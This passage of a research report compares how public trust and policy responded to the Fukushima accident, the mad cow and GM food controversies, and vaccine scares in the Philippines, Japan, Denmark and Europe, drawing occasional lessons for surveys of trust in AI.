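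Support after the accident is a slightly better guide to policy. An Ipsos poll of 24 countries, described in NucNet's *Public opinion influenced by Fukushima Daiichi says global survey*, found that 43% of people in Britain supported building new plants, compared with 17% in Italy and 15% in Germany. Support was even lower in Mexico (13%) and Brazil (11%), but both kept their reactors. Widespread opposition seems to have led to a phase-out only where the political system gave opponents a way to influence policy.

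Italy had closed its reactors after a vote that followed Chernobyl, but Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to build new ones. Opponents had already secured a referendum on the plan before the Fukushima accident. In June 2011, about 94% of voters rejected nuclear power, and turnout narrowly passed the 50% needed to make the result binding. Without the accident, turnout might well have been too low.

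Swiss citizens also vote on nuclear power. In February 2011, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Bern supported replacing an old nuclear plant with a new one. Opponents could force a national vote on any new plant, and with a majority that thin, even a moderate change in opinion was enough to stop the plans. The government decided on a gradual phase-out in May 2011, and in 2017 voters approved a law that bans new plants.

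Party politics mattered more in Germany. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's centre-right government had extended the life of the reactors months before the accident. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension. Two weeks later her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 60 years, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time. That summer, parliament voted to close all reactors by 2022. Public hostility to nuclear power made the reversal attractive, but that hostility was decades old, and Merkel had extended the reactors' life despite it the year before. The accident turned it into an immediate electoral threat because a strong Green party was ready to benefit.

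No large British party was in a similar position. The Conservatives and Labour both wanted new plants, and officials worked with the industry on a publicity strategy to keep the accident from damaging support. British newspapers wrote less often than German and Belgian ones about what Fukushima meant for reactors at home. In France, the Socialists agreed with the Greens in late 2011 to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about 75% to 50%. They put the target into law in 2015, but governments postponed it and parliament abolished it in 2023.

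Japan shows that a collapse of trust doesn't determine policy, even in the country where the accident happened. The restart of two reactors in 2012 led to demonstrations that were unusually large for Japan. The government announced that it would phase out nuclear power by the 2030s, but qualified this within days. Poortinga and colleagues note that Japanese environmental groups had little access to policymaking. Instead of a phase-out, the government introduced stricter safety standards in 2013, and by June 2019 nine reactors had met them and resumed operation.

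Governments can also influence public opinion, so it is hard to say how much of the policy change came from the public. Merkel acted before WIN-Gallup had interviewed anyone, and Germans who turned against nuclear power in late March had just seen their chancellor do the same. Latré and colleagues make a similar point about the speed of official responses. Bauer and colleagues, summarizing a study of European policy by Bernardi and others, say that governments changed course only where several conditions came together. The Italian, Swiss and German cases fit that view.

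By 2025 much of this had begun to reverse. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, but in a 2025 survey by the polling company Innofact, 55% of Germans favoured a return to nuclear power. The government that took office that year had no plans to reopen the plants. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in May 2025. The Italian cabinet approved a bill that year to allow nuclear power again, and the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban on new plants. Britain committed to building another large plant, Sizewell C.

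In February 2025, Japan dropped from its energy plan the goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026, Tepco, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. The reactor is at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant that leaked in 2007.

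## Mad cow disease and genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

Memories of Chernobyl may have shaped how countries reacted to Fukushima, another nuclear accident. A failure can also change how people see a different technology. Many Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s, soon after learning that the British government had been wrong about the safety of beef. GM food had not been shown to harm anyone, and Americans ate it with little protest. The usual explanation is that Americans trusted their food regulators and Europeans didn't.

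That explanation is only partly right. The beef scandal probably hardened opposition to GM food, especially in Britain. But Europeans were more worried about genetic engineering than Americans were before the scandal, and the best-known figures exaggerate the difference in trust between them.

### Beef and soybeans in 1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through cattle feed made from the remains of other cattle. Vets discovered it in Britain in November 1986. As James and Marks (2006) recount in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, the government restricted what went into cattle feed in 1988 but kept assuring the public that people couldn't catch the disease from meat. In 1990 a cat caught it, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In 1995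 a nineteen-year-old died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a similar illness in humans, and the government did not investigate his death.

On 20 March 1996, the government announced that ten young people had a new variant of the human disease and that infected beef might be the cause. Consumption of British beef fell by 40%. The variant has since killed just under 180 people in Britain.

That autumn, American farmers harvested their first GM soybeans. These made up only about 2% of the crop, but exporters shipped them to Europe mixed with ordinary soybeans. The European Union (EU) had approved them, and their developer, Monsanto, chose not to label them. The political scientist David Vogel describes the reaction in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (2001). Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes of soybeans, and British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein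 foods". Monsanto ran advertisements in Britain to win people over, but the share of consumers with a negative opinion of GM products rose from 44% to 51% during the campaign.

In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had damaged the organs of laboratory rats. His institute suspended him and leading plant scientists rejected his findings, but press coverage of GM food kept growing until 1999. That June, EU environment ministers backed a moratorium on new GM products.

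In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in 1994 that a genetically modified (GM) tomato was as safe as any other and did not require a special label for it. By about 2000, more than half of the American soybean crop was GM.

### Were the trust figures comparable?

In *Worlds apart?*, Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999) asked why Americans seemed untroubled by genetically modified food when it was causing so many difficulties in Europe. They drew on surveys from 1996 and 1997 and an analysis of press coverage and policy. Other researchers often cite the paper for the view that trust in regulators explained the difference.

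Citing a *Harvard Business Review* article, Vogel reports that about 90% of Americans believed what the US Department of Agriculture said about biotechnology, while only 12% of Europeans trusted their national regulators. But believing a department's statements on one subject is different from trusting regulators in general, and Vogel doesn't give the wording of either question. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, has sometimes asked people to choose the source they trust most from a list. If the list has ten sources, each will get 10% on average, even if everyone trusts all ten.

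Surveys that asked other questions found more trust in Europe. In the 1996 Eurobarometer, according to James and Marks, 40% of people in Britain had confidence in the companies, universities and public bodies that develop or regulate biotechnology. The Independent reported a private poll for British ministers in which 35% trusted the government to make decisions about biotechnology for them. British trust was low, but much of the 78-point gap between Americans and Europeans probably comes from the questions asked.

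In *The "trust gap" hypothesis*, Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003) made a fairer comparison, using the 1999 Eurobarometer and a parallel American telephone survey from 2000. People's trust in any single institution only weakly predicted whether they wanted biotechnology encouraged. The gap between their trust in different institutions was a better predictor. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries trust the food industry, but 30% trust environmental groups in the first country and 80% do in the second. When the industry and environmental groups disagree about GM food, people in the second country are more likely to believe the environmentalists, even though trust in the industry is the same in both countries. Surveys about AI mostly measure trust in companies and governments. They could be more informative if they also measured trust in AI's critics.

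Americans were also calm partly because many did not know that GM food was on sale. In August 1999, only 33% were aware that supermarkets sold it. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (2000) cites a survey in which 55% had heard or read little or nothing about biotechnology. But in a January 1999 *Time* magazine survey, 81% wanted mandatory labels on GM food. Priest (2000), in *U.S. public opinion divided over biotechnology?*, called the conventional picture of unconcerned Americans "at once both accurate and misleading". Many Americans have worried about GM food since then, too. ISAAA's *Americans Divided Over Food Science* (2016) reports a Pew survey in which 39% thought it was worse for their health than other food.

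### Did the beef scandal turn Europeans against GM food?

Europeans were already more worried than Americans in 1995, the year before the British announcement. The first two columns below come from surveys cited by Vogel, and the third comes from Gaskell's (2000) analysis of the 1999 Eurobarometer in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*.

| % of people | Genetic engineering is a serious health hazard, 1995 | Genetic modification is a serious risk in food, late 1990s | Opponents of GM food, 1999 |
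|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Austria | 60 | 69 | 70 |
| Germany | 57 | 50 | 51 |
| Netherlands | 48 | – | 25 |
| Britain | 39 | 39 | 53 |
| France | 38 | – | 65 |
| United States | 21 | 14 | – |

BSE can't have caused the gap in 1995, when few people outside Britain had reason to think that it endangered them. The British also didn't become more likely to see a serious risk between the first two surveys, though the wording differed. Vogel cites other figures in which strong opposition to GM food in Britain rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998, and he considers it "impossible to exaggerate" the effect of BSE on European attitudes. But the unlabelled soybeans, Pusztai's potatoes and the cloning of Dolly the sheep also came in those two years, so we can't attribute the whole rise to BSE.

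Comparing European countries is a better test. If BSE was the main cause of opposition to GM food, opposition should have been strongest where the most cattle were infected. Britain had by far the most cases, followed within the EU by Ireland and Portugal. But opposition was 53% in Britain, the same as in the EU as a whole, and only 44% in Ireland and 45% in Portugal. It was strongest in Greece (81%) and Austria, neither of which had found an infected cow by then.

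Opposition in a country has many causes, so it also helps to look at how each country's support changed over time. Gaskell ranked 15 countries by their support for seven uses of biotechnology. Britain was the eighth least supportive in 1996 and the seventh least in 1999. Greece went from eleventh least supportive to least supportive, possibly because of an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts. This comparison would miss any immediate effect of the mad cow scandal, because the 1996 survey took place in the autumn, months after the British announcement.

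Europeans also turned against GM food less sharply than the figures suggest. Gaskell's team asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Opponents were people who called it risky and answered no to the other three questions. Between 1996 and 1999, their share rose from 39% to 53% among people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns, but only from 20% to 24% among all respondents. The share of supporters among all respondents fell further, from 32% to 21%, so many people seem to have moved from support to doubt without becoming firm opponents.

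There are still good reasons to think that distrust spread from beef to GM food. In both cases, experts assured people that a new way of producing food was safe, and they had been wrong about beef, where the danger took years to appear. Opposition also grew mainly in farming and food. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of opponents rose by 14 percentage points for GM food and 13 for GM crops, but by only 4 for medicines made with GM bacteria. If people had lost trust in genetic engineering in general, opposition to these medicines should have risen more.

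Medicines also offer patients an obvious benefit, while the first GM crops mainly cut costs for farmers. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, questioned the common view that people rejected GM food because they misjudged its risks. A lack of benefits could explain the pattern just as well. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who remembers the beef scandal has little reason to take even a small risk for a tomato that tastes and costs the same.

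BSE probably made people in much of Europe less likely to believe official assurances about food, but how far they then turned against GM food depended more on national politics than on the number of BSE cases. Earlier scandals could also affect how people react when AI fails. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system called Horizon, which was not AI. When an AI system fails, people who followed that scandal may be quicker to blame the system and the officials who defend it. A survey that asks only about trust in AI could miss this effect.

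### Farmers, supermarkets and older laws

Vogel points out that European farmers had little to gain from keeping American crops out, because Europe grew nearly all the corn it needed and hardly any soybeans, and restrictions could make their animal feed more expensive. Some American officials still suspected that Europe was protecting its farmers, and the American share of Europe's corn imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999. But large farming interests in France and Britain wanted GM seeds, and European companies such as Novartis and Zeneca were developing them. In 1997 France was the only country to vote for allowing farmers to grow GM corn. It changed its position after an election that year brought the Greens into government.

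Supermarkets mattered more. The head of Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, belonged to Greenpeace, and in 1998 he announced a range of products without GM soy. Bigger chains followed, mainly to protect their competitive position, according to Gaskell. Shoppers had not forced every chain to do this. Sainsbury's tomato paste labelled as GM had sold well before the chain gave up GM food altogether (Nettleton, 1999). The withdrawals then seemed to confirm people's fears. In Gaskell's focus groups, people said that they had been eating unsafe food for years and nobody had told them. A company that withdraws an AI product after a scandal could cause similar alarm, even if it only wants to avoid bad publicity.

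American and European law had also diverged before the beef scandal. American officials decided in the 1980s to judge a GM crop by the finished product, so a GM tomato that resembled an ordinary one needed no special rules. The EU regulated the process of genetic modification itself. Its 1990 directive required a risk assessment before anyone planted a GM crop outdoors, and allowed each member state to object to sales or impose a provisional ban. This gave a few wary governments a way to delay approvals for everyone. Denmark and Austria were using the directive against a GM oilseed crop before March 1996.

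Vogel argues that from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American rules on health and the environment were generally stricter than European ones, and Americans were more suspicious of officials and new technologies. A lasting European preference for caution therefore doesn't explain much. He suspects that the figures of 90% and 12% might have been reversed twenty years earlier. The ranking of countries by trust in AI has lasted about five years, but it may not last for twenty.

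### How far British trust recovered

British confidence in the companies, universities and public bodies responsible for biotechnology fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% in 2002. This surprised James and Marks, because Slovic's work suggests that trust returns more slowly than it disappears. Here confidence rose 16 points in three years, after falling 6 points in the previous three. We cannot tell from these figures whether trust returned to its level before the beef scandal, because the first survey came after the announcement.

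The Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, may account for some of the rise in confidence. Until then, the agriculture ministry had both promoted British farming and helped to police the safety of its products. The new agency did not promote farming, and it made its decisions at public meetings. But confidence in companies and universities also rose, and the creation of a government agency doesn't easily explain that. Press coverage of GM food had also become less frequent and less negative after 1999. James and Marks favour an explanation based on people's knowledge of science and their existing attitudes.

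Other evidence suggests that Britain did not remain especially distrustful. *Trust in Food* (Kjærnes, Harvey and Warde, 2007) uses surveys from six European countries, carried out as part of a project that ran from 2002 to 2004. Trust in food was high in Britain, Denmark and Norway, relatively low in Germany, and low in Italy and Portugal (Innovations Report, *Europeans’ trust in food highest for fruits and vegetables*). Britain, the country BSE had hit hardest, was therefore among the most trusting of the six only about seven years after the announcement.

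British trust in food itself may never have collapsed, so this recovery may be smaller than it looks. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) describes a poll from before the new agency existed. Most people didn't trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate.

Agencies separate from industry seem to earn more trust than the companies they supervise. FoodNavigator's *Consumer trust in food industry fares badly in EU survey* (2013) reports that 73% of people in the EU trusted bodies such as Britain's Food Standards Agency, compared with 38% for food manufacturers and 35% for supermarkets. Without an earlier survey with the same question, nobody can tell how much of that trust came from the reforms.

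### What happened to the rules

Several European governments responded to the food scares by setting up new institutions. France created a food safety agency in 1999, and the EU opened the European Food Safety Authority in 2002. The German government had maintained that the country's cattle were free of BSE. When the disease appeared there in late 2000, two ministers resigned, and a Green politician took over the agriculture ministry, which also became responsible for consumer protection.

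The rules on GM food became stricter too. From 2000 the EU required labels on food with at least 1% GM content, and it approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. A 2015 law made it easier for member states to ban cultivation, and more than half did. European farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of corn grown mostly in Spain. British trust had rebounded by 2002, but the restrictions remained. Laws that come out of a period of distrust can outlast it, because they stay in force until a new majority repeals them.

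American rules changed much less. Prepared Foods reported in 2001 that the FDA had proposed requiring companies to consult it at least 120 days before launching a new GM food, but the agency never completed the rule. Congress passed a national labelling law only in 2016. Vogel points out that the United States had no recent regulatory failure as serious as BSE, and that its established agencies seemed to work reasonably well. He later expanded his comparison of the two systems in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012).

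The EU has loosened its rules for newer methods that make small, targeted changes to a plant's genes. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants fell under the GM laws. According to the European Commission, the EU adopted a regulation on 17 June 2026 that replaces this approach from July 2028. Under the new rules, set out in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most GM rules. Plants with more complex changes, and those engineered to tolerate weedkillers, will still need a risk assessment and a label, and member states can still ban farmers from growing them.

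England, where the beef scandal began, opened its market to similar plants earlier, in November 2025. The EU's change remains controversial. *New GMOs* (2026), a statement on EUbusiness, accuses the European Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Seed bags for the exempt plants will carry a label, but food made from the plants won't need one. The lack of labels was one of the main complaints about the soybeans of 1996.

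## Vaccine scares since 2013

Vaccine scares offer a better test of baseline trust than food scares do. Since 2015, researchers have asked people in many countries the same questions about vaccines, so for some scares they know what the public thought beforehand. Health services also record how many people get vaccinated, which shows whether people who say they have lost trust act on it.

In the best-documented scares, the level of trust beforehand poorly predicted how far vaccination fell. How officials responded seems to have mattered more, especially for how long the damage lasted.

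Most of the survey evidence comes from the Vaccine Confidence Index, which asks people whether they agree that vaccines are safe, effective and important for children. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) combined 290 of these surveys, with 284,381 respondents in 149 countries. Parents were more likely to have had a child vaccinated in countries where more people strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, but the correlation was only 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the belief that vaccines are important. The measure of vaccination was crude, because it counted parents if any of their children had ever had any vaccine. Still, such weak correlations suggest that confidence can fall a long way without a similar fall in vaccination.

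### The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, which can be fatal. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. By then more than 830,000 children had received it. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of the children in the programme had already had dengue. The warning therefore applied to perhaps 125,000 to 165,000 children, but most parents could not tell whether their own child was among them.

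Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, compared surveys from before and after the announcement:

| % who strongly agree that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93 | 32 |
| Safe | 82 | 21 |
| Effective | 82 | 22 |

These figures count only the strongest answer, so they make the collapse look larger than it was. The share of Filipinos who agreed at all fell from nearly 100% to between 60% and 80%, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) official quoted in *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear*. Many people had apparently moved from strong to mild agreement. The surveys in the index also didn't all offer the same middle answers, as de Figueiredo and colleagues point out, and a survey with more mild options will probably get fewer strong answers.

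Confidence then partly recovered. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that in December 2019 the share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe was 23 points below its 2015 level, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 40 points. Their model probably smooths out sudden changes, so recovery probably doesn't explain all of the difference between this estimate and the 61-point fall in the table. The Philippines ranked among the ten most confident countries in 2015, but no higher than 70th in 2019.

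Most countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by changing their guidelines and the vaccine's label, according to the American broadcaster VOA. In the Philippines, a new government had taken office a few months after the vaccinations began. Larson told VOA that the announcement became an opportunity to attack the previous government for buying the vaccine.

For *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery*, Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 policymakers who worked on vaccination in the country. The Public Attorney's office had investigated a child's death with a televised autopsy, and some officials claimed that children had died because of the previous government's corruption. Education officials blamed the health department for a badly designed school programme. Legal investigations often barred the health department's medical staff from explaining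 the risk to the public. The government banned the vaccine in February 2019.

The fall in confidence fits the disappointment hypothesis well. Nearly everyone had believed in vaccines, and many then heard from their own officials that corruption had killed children. This is the kind of failure that made loyal customers and employees angriest. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. Argentina, Bangladesh and Ethiopia also ranked near the top in 2015, but none was among the six countries where de Figueiredo and colleagues found that confidence had fallen on at least two of the three questions.

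It is much harder to say that high trust caused the fall. The Philippines had given Dengvaxia to more children than any other country, so exposure was also unusually high, and the political fight might have damaged confidence anywhere. Comparisons with wary countries such as France are also limited because confidence there had little room to fall. Only 9% of people in France strongly agreed in 2015 that vaccines are safe.

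### Did Filipinos stop vaccinating their children?

There are many reports of parents refusing other vaccines after the announcement. The German broadcaster DW reported that some rejected polio and measles vaccines, and that the controversy also affected deworming and eye tests. Measles and polio outbreaks followed in 2019.

The numbers are less clear. A standard measure of routine vaccination is the share of infants who get all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. WHO and UNICEF's *Philippines* (2026) shows two very different pictures of it:

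| % of infants with three doses | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official government figure | 55 | 85 | 69 | 65 | 71 |
| Household surveys | 72 | 80 | – | – | 80 |

By the government's figures, coverage fell by 20 points between 2016 and 2018. Sixteen of those points were lost in 2017, and Sanofi made its announcement only at the end of November that year, so the scare can't explain much of the 2017 drop. WHO and UNICEF set the 2016 figure aside as unreliable because it had jumped by 30 points in a year, and the government changed the source of its population figures in 2017. WHO and UNICEF do think doubts about vaccines and problems reaching remote areas may have contributed to the lower figures for 2017 and 2018.

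Household surveys, in which interviewers look at vaccination cards or ask mothers, found the same coverage for children born in 2016 and in 2019. They don't cover children born in 2017 or 2018, so they could have missed a fall that lasted a year or two. Zhang, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, used the same series of surveys to check whether children had completed their vaccines on schedule. For diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the share who had fell from 72.9% in 2013 to 69.3% in 2022. For the two doses of measles vaccine, it rose from 44.8% in 2017 to 58.9% in 2022. But the share of children who had received no diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from 8.8% in 2013 to 15.8% in 2022. A minority of families may have stopped vaccinating while most carried on, although the 2022 figure also reflects the pandemic.

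The outbreaks of 2019 also had older causes. The Philippines ran out of this combined vaccine for four months in 2014 and for six to nine months in 2015, which left many children unprotected before the bad news about Dengvaxia. Strong confidence in vaccine safety fell by three quarters, but routine vaccination probably fell by much less, so a forecast based on the polls would have badly overestimated the change in behaviour.

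### Fears about the HPV vaccine in Japan, Denmark and Ireland

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and many countries vaccinate girls against it at about age 12. In Japan, Denmark and Ireland, newspapers and television reported on girls who had become ill after the vaccination. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused their illnesses, but many parents reacted as if there had been a safety failure.

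Ellingson, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, describe how these and four other countries responded. The coverage figures below are for girls who had at least one dose:

| | Denmark | Ireland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the scare | About 95% | Above 85% | 70–80% |
| Lowest coverage | 47% (2016) | 55% (2016) | Below 1% (2014–2015) |
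| Government's recommendation | Never withdrawn | Never withdrawn | Suspended from June 2013 to April 2022 |
| National campaign for the vaccine | 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | None until 2022 |
| Coverage in 2024 | 89% | 73% | 39% |

In March 2013 the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on a teenager who had difficulty walking and doing arithmetic after her HPV vaccination, and parents formed a victims' group with the support of politicians, doctors and lawyers. In May an official committee found no sign that the vaccine was unsafe, but in June the government stopped actively recommending it, although girls could still get it free. The health ministry called this a temporary measure, according to *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan*, but it lasted almost nine years. Each time the committee dismissed a link between the vaccine and the symptoms, hostile news coverage and pressure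 from the victims' group kept the government from restoring the recommendation.

The Danish and Irish governments kept recommending the vaccine but were slow to defend it. Danish newspapers had published critical stories since early 2013, and a television documentary in March 2015 suggested that the authorities had not been open about the vaccine's safety. The number of negative articles rose from 140 in 2014 to 1,329 in 2015. The health authorities, doctors and the Danish Cancer Society didn't start their joint campaign until May 2017. In Ireland, parents' groups spread their claims on social media, which the health service didn't use at the time. An alliance of about three dozen organisations began to answer them in July 2017, a year and a half after a critical documentary. Both campaigns relied heavily on women who had developed cervical cancer, including Laura Brennan, who became widely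 known in Ireland before she died of it in 2019.

Trust before the scare can't easily explain why Japan fared so much worse in the long run, because parents in all three countries readily accepted the vaccine at first. Denmark had the highest initial uptake, and Danes are among the most trusting people in Europe, yet uptake halved there. But nobody used the Vaccine Confidence Index in Japan before 2013. By late 2015, only 9% of Japanese people strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, one of the lowest shares in the world. The scare may have caused that, but some of the distrust may be older, since Japan had withdrawn its combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 1993 after it caused cases of meningitis.

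Uptake of the HPV vaccine in Japan closely followed the government's policy. It fell from over 70% to under 1% within a year of the government suspending its recommendation, far more than in Denmark, and rose again once the recommendation returned. Parents didn't turn against vaccination in general. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* cites a survey from 2017 and 2018 in which about 96% of young children had received the vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a cause of meningitis. The government had kept recommending that vaccine and newspapers had not attacked it, so the recommendation alone may not explain the difference in uptake.

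### Why recovery was faster in some places

Two Brazilian states had similar scares over the HPV vaccine in 2014. In Bertioga, in the state of São Paulo, eleven girls reported headaches, fainting and paralysed legs after vaccination. Neurologists and psychiatrists examined them promptly and concluded that the symptoms were psychological. The girls soon recovered, and uptake in the state didn't fall. In Acre, in the Amazon, dozens of girls reported similar symptoms, but the health ministry didn't ask specialists to investigate until 2019. The specialists reached the same conclusion, which many families rejected. Uptake in Acre fell from 100% to 42% between 2015 and 2023.

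Both states shared a national government and vaccination programme, so the speed of the investigation is a plausible reason for the difference. But Acre also had more cases and is much poorer and more remote than São Paulo. No survey measured how much people in either state trusted vaccines beforehand.

Of the seven countries that Ellingson and colleagues studied, three others had governments that halted vaccination, stopped recommending it or had only tried it in pilots. Their pauses lasted years. Japan took almost nine years to resume its recommendation. Mongolia stopped a pilot in 2012 and began a national programme in 2024. India suspended a trial programme in 2010 after four girls died, though investigators later found that they died of poisoning, drowning and fever. It launched a national programme only in February 2026.

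These pauses may partly reflect how strong the opposition was. A government is more likely to suspend a vaccine where parents and politicians are already hostile to it, and the same hostility would slow the recovery. Uptake can also collapse even when officials continue to support the vaccine. In Colombia, more than 500 girls in one town fell ill in 2014 with symptoms that the national health institute later judged to be psychological. First-dose uptake fell from 98% to 14% and had recovered only to 60% by 2024.

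Ellingson and colleagues advise governments to respond "within days not years". The Brazilian comparison supports this, but Denmark and Ireland recovered most of their uptake after waiting much longer, so a late response can work. In the meantime, though, more than 26,000 Danish girls had missed the vaccine, according to a modelling study cited in the paper. Uptake might also have risen without the campaigns as newspapers lost interest. The sample of seven countries is selective. It leaves out the United Kingdom, which had a scare but no drop in uptake, so it provides little evidence about why some publics stay calm.

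### The AstraZeneca suspensions of March 2021

In March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported rare blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports that 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Denmark, had suspended the vaccine by 16 March. Two days later, the European Medicines Agency declared that the vaccine was safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries then resumed vaccination.

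The polling company YouGov asked about the vaccine's safety in February and again after the suspensions. *‘Erring on the side of rare events’?* reports that in the second poll, 55% of Germans and 61% of French people considered the vaccine unsafe. According to YouGov, those shares had risen by 15 and 18 points since February. The share who considered it safe fell from 54% to 36% in Italy and from 59% to 38% in Spain. In Britain, 77% still considered it safe, almost as many as in February.

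Spain and Italy had been more trusting than France and Germany, and the share of people there who considered the vaccine safe fell from a majority to a minority. That looks like disappointment. Britain had been the most trusting of the five countries and barely reacted, which looks more like cushioning. But Britain did not suspend the vaccine in March, scientists at Oxford had developed it, and millions of Britons had already had it without trouble. With only five countries and such large differences, the polls can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of the suspensions.

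A suspension can itself lower confidence in a vaccine. When American health officials recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021, the share of Americans who thought it safe fell from 52% to 37%. Yet people's opinion of one vaccine may have little effect on whether they get vaccinated. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference in how uptake changed between countries that paused the vaccine and countries that didn't, either for AstraZeneca's vaccine or for all COVID-19 vaccines together. The comparison would miss any drop in uptake that the news caused in both groups, because people in countries without a pause also heard about the blood clots.

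Other vaccines were available, so people could avoid AstraZeneca's and still protect themselves. After an AI failure, people might similarly switch to another company's chatbot. The reaction would then show up in the failed company's share of users but not in total use.

The official all-clear seems to have helped. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, used a survey that was already running in and around Luxembourg to compare people who answered shortly before the agency's statement of 18 March with people who answered shortly afterwards. The two groups should be similar in most respects, so a sharp difference between their answers probably comes from the events of that day. Willingness to get vaccinated had been falling steeply, and it recovered substantially once the vaccine was back in use. The agency's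 statement and the end of the suspensions came almost together, so the study can't separate their effects.

### Was Denmark cushioned?

Denmark was among the first countries to suspend AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, on 11 March 2021. On 14 April it became the first country in Europe to drop the vaccine altogether, although the European Medicines Agency still recommended it. The decision delayed Denmark's vaccination programme by several weeks. Danes remained willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and by September more than 80% of people aged 12 and over were fully vaccinated.

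The cushioning hypothesis predicts this for a country where people trust the authorities. But Danes had also trusted their authorities before the HPV scare, and uptake of that vaccine fell by half. Trust was high both times, so it can't by itself explain why the outcomes were so different.

How officials behaved may be part of the answer. The 2015 documentary made the authorities appear to be hiding a danger. In 2021 they announced one themselves and stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine because of it, which made it hard to accuse them of a cover-up. High trust may soften a reaction only as long as people believe that officials are being honest with them, as the research on customers and employees also suggests. Urgency and the availability of substitutes are other possible explanations. Parents deciding about a cancer that might strike their daughter decades later can easily wait, while an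 adult in a pandemic has an urgent reason to get vaccinated. Danes could also get Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine instead, but parents who feared the HPV vaccine had no real substitute.

### When a society agrees that science can be trusted

A country's average level of trust doesn't show how much its people agree. Suppose everyone in one country rates their trust in scientists at 7 out of 10, while half the people in another rate it at 4 and the other half at 10. Both countries average 7, but only the first has a consensus. In *Trust in science, social consensus, and vaccine confidence*, Sturgis and colleagues (2021) tested whether consensus matters, using a 2018 survey of more than 100 countries.

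They used a multilevel model, as Latré and colleagues did for Fukushima. In simplified form:

vaccine confidence = *a* + *b* × own trust + *c* × country's average trust + *d* × own trust × consensus + error

The coefficient *b* compares people within a country, and *c* shows whether people in trusting countries are more confident in vaccines than equally trusting people elsewhere. The *d* term lets the link between a person's trust and their confidence in vaccines vary by country. Sturgis and colleagues found that this link is stronger where more people agree that science and scientists are trustworthy. Perhaps people who trust scientists hear fewer objections to vaccines from neighbours and politicians in those countries than in divided ones.

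If the link between trust in scientists and vaccine confidence also holds when people's trust changes, a consensus could make a failure more damaging. As an invented example, suppose each point of trust in scientists goes with 4 points of vaccine confidence in a country with a strong consensus and 2 points in a divided one. A scandal that lowers trust in scientists by 2 points in both countries would then lower vaccine confidence by 8 points in the first and 4 in the second. But a consensus might also make trust in scientists less likely to fall, because fewer public figures are ready to exploit a scandal. A consensus could therefore lead to a milder reaction to most failures and a harsher one to the few that discredit the scientists themselves.

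The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show what happens when trust falls. An experimental study also gives reason for caution about cause and effect. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) found that people who believe scientists agree about vaccines tend to view vaccines more favourably. Telling participants about the scientists' agreement changed their beliefs about how far scientists agree, but did not significantly change their views of vaccines. That study concerned agreement among scientists rather than in society, but it shows how a strong correlation can exist without the effect it seems to imply.

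## Crashes of self-driving and driver-assistance cars in the United States and China

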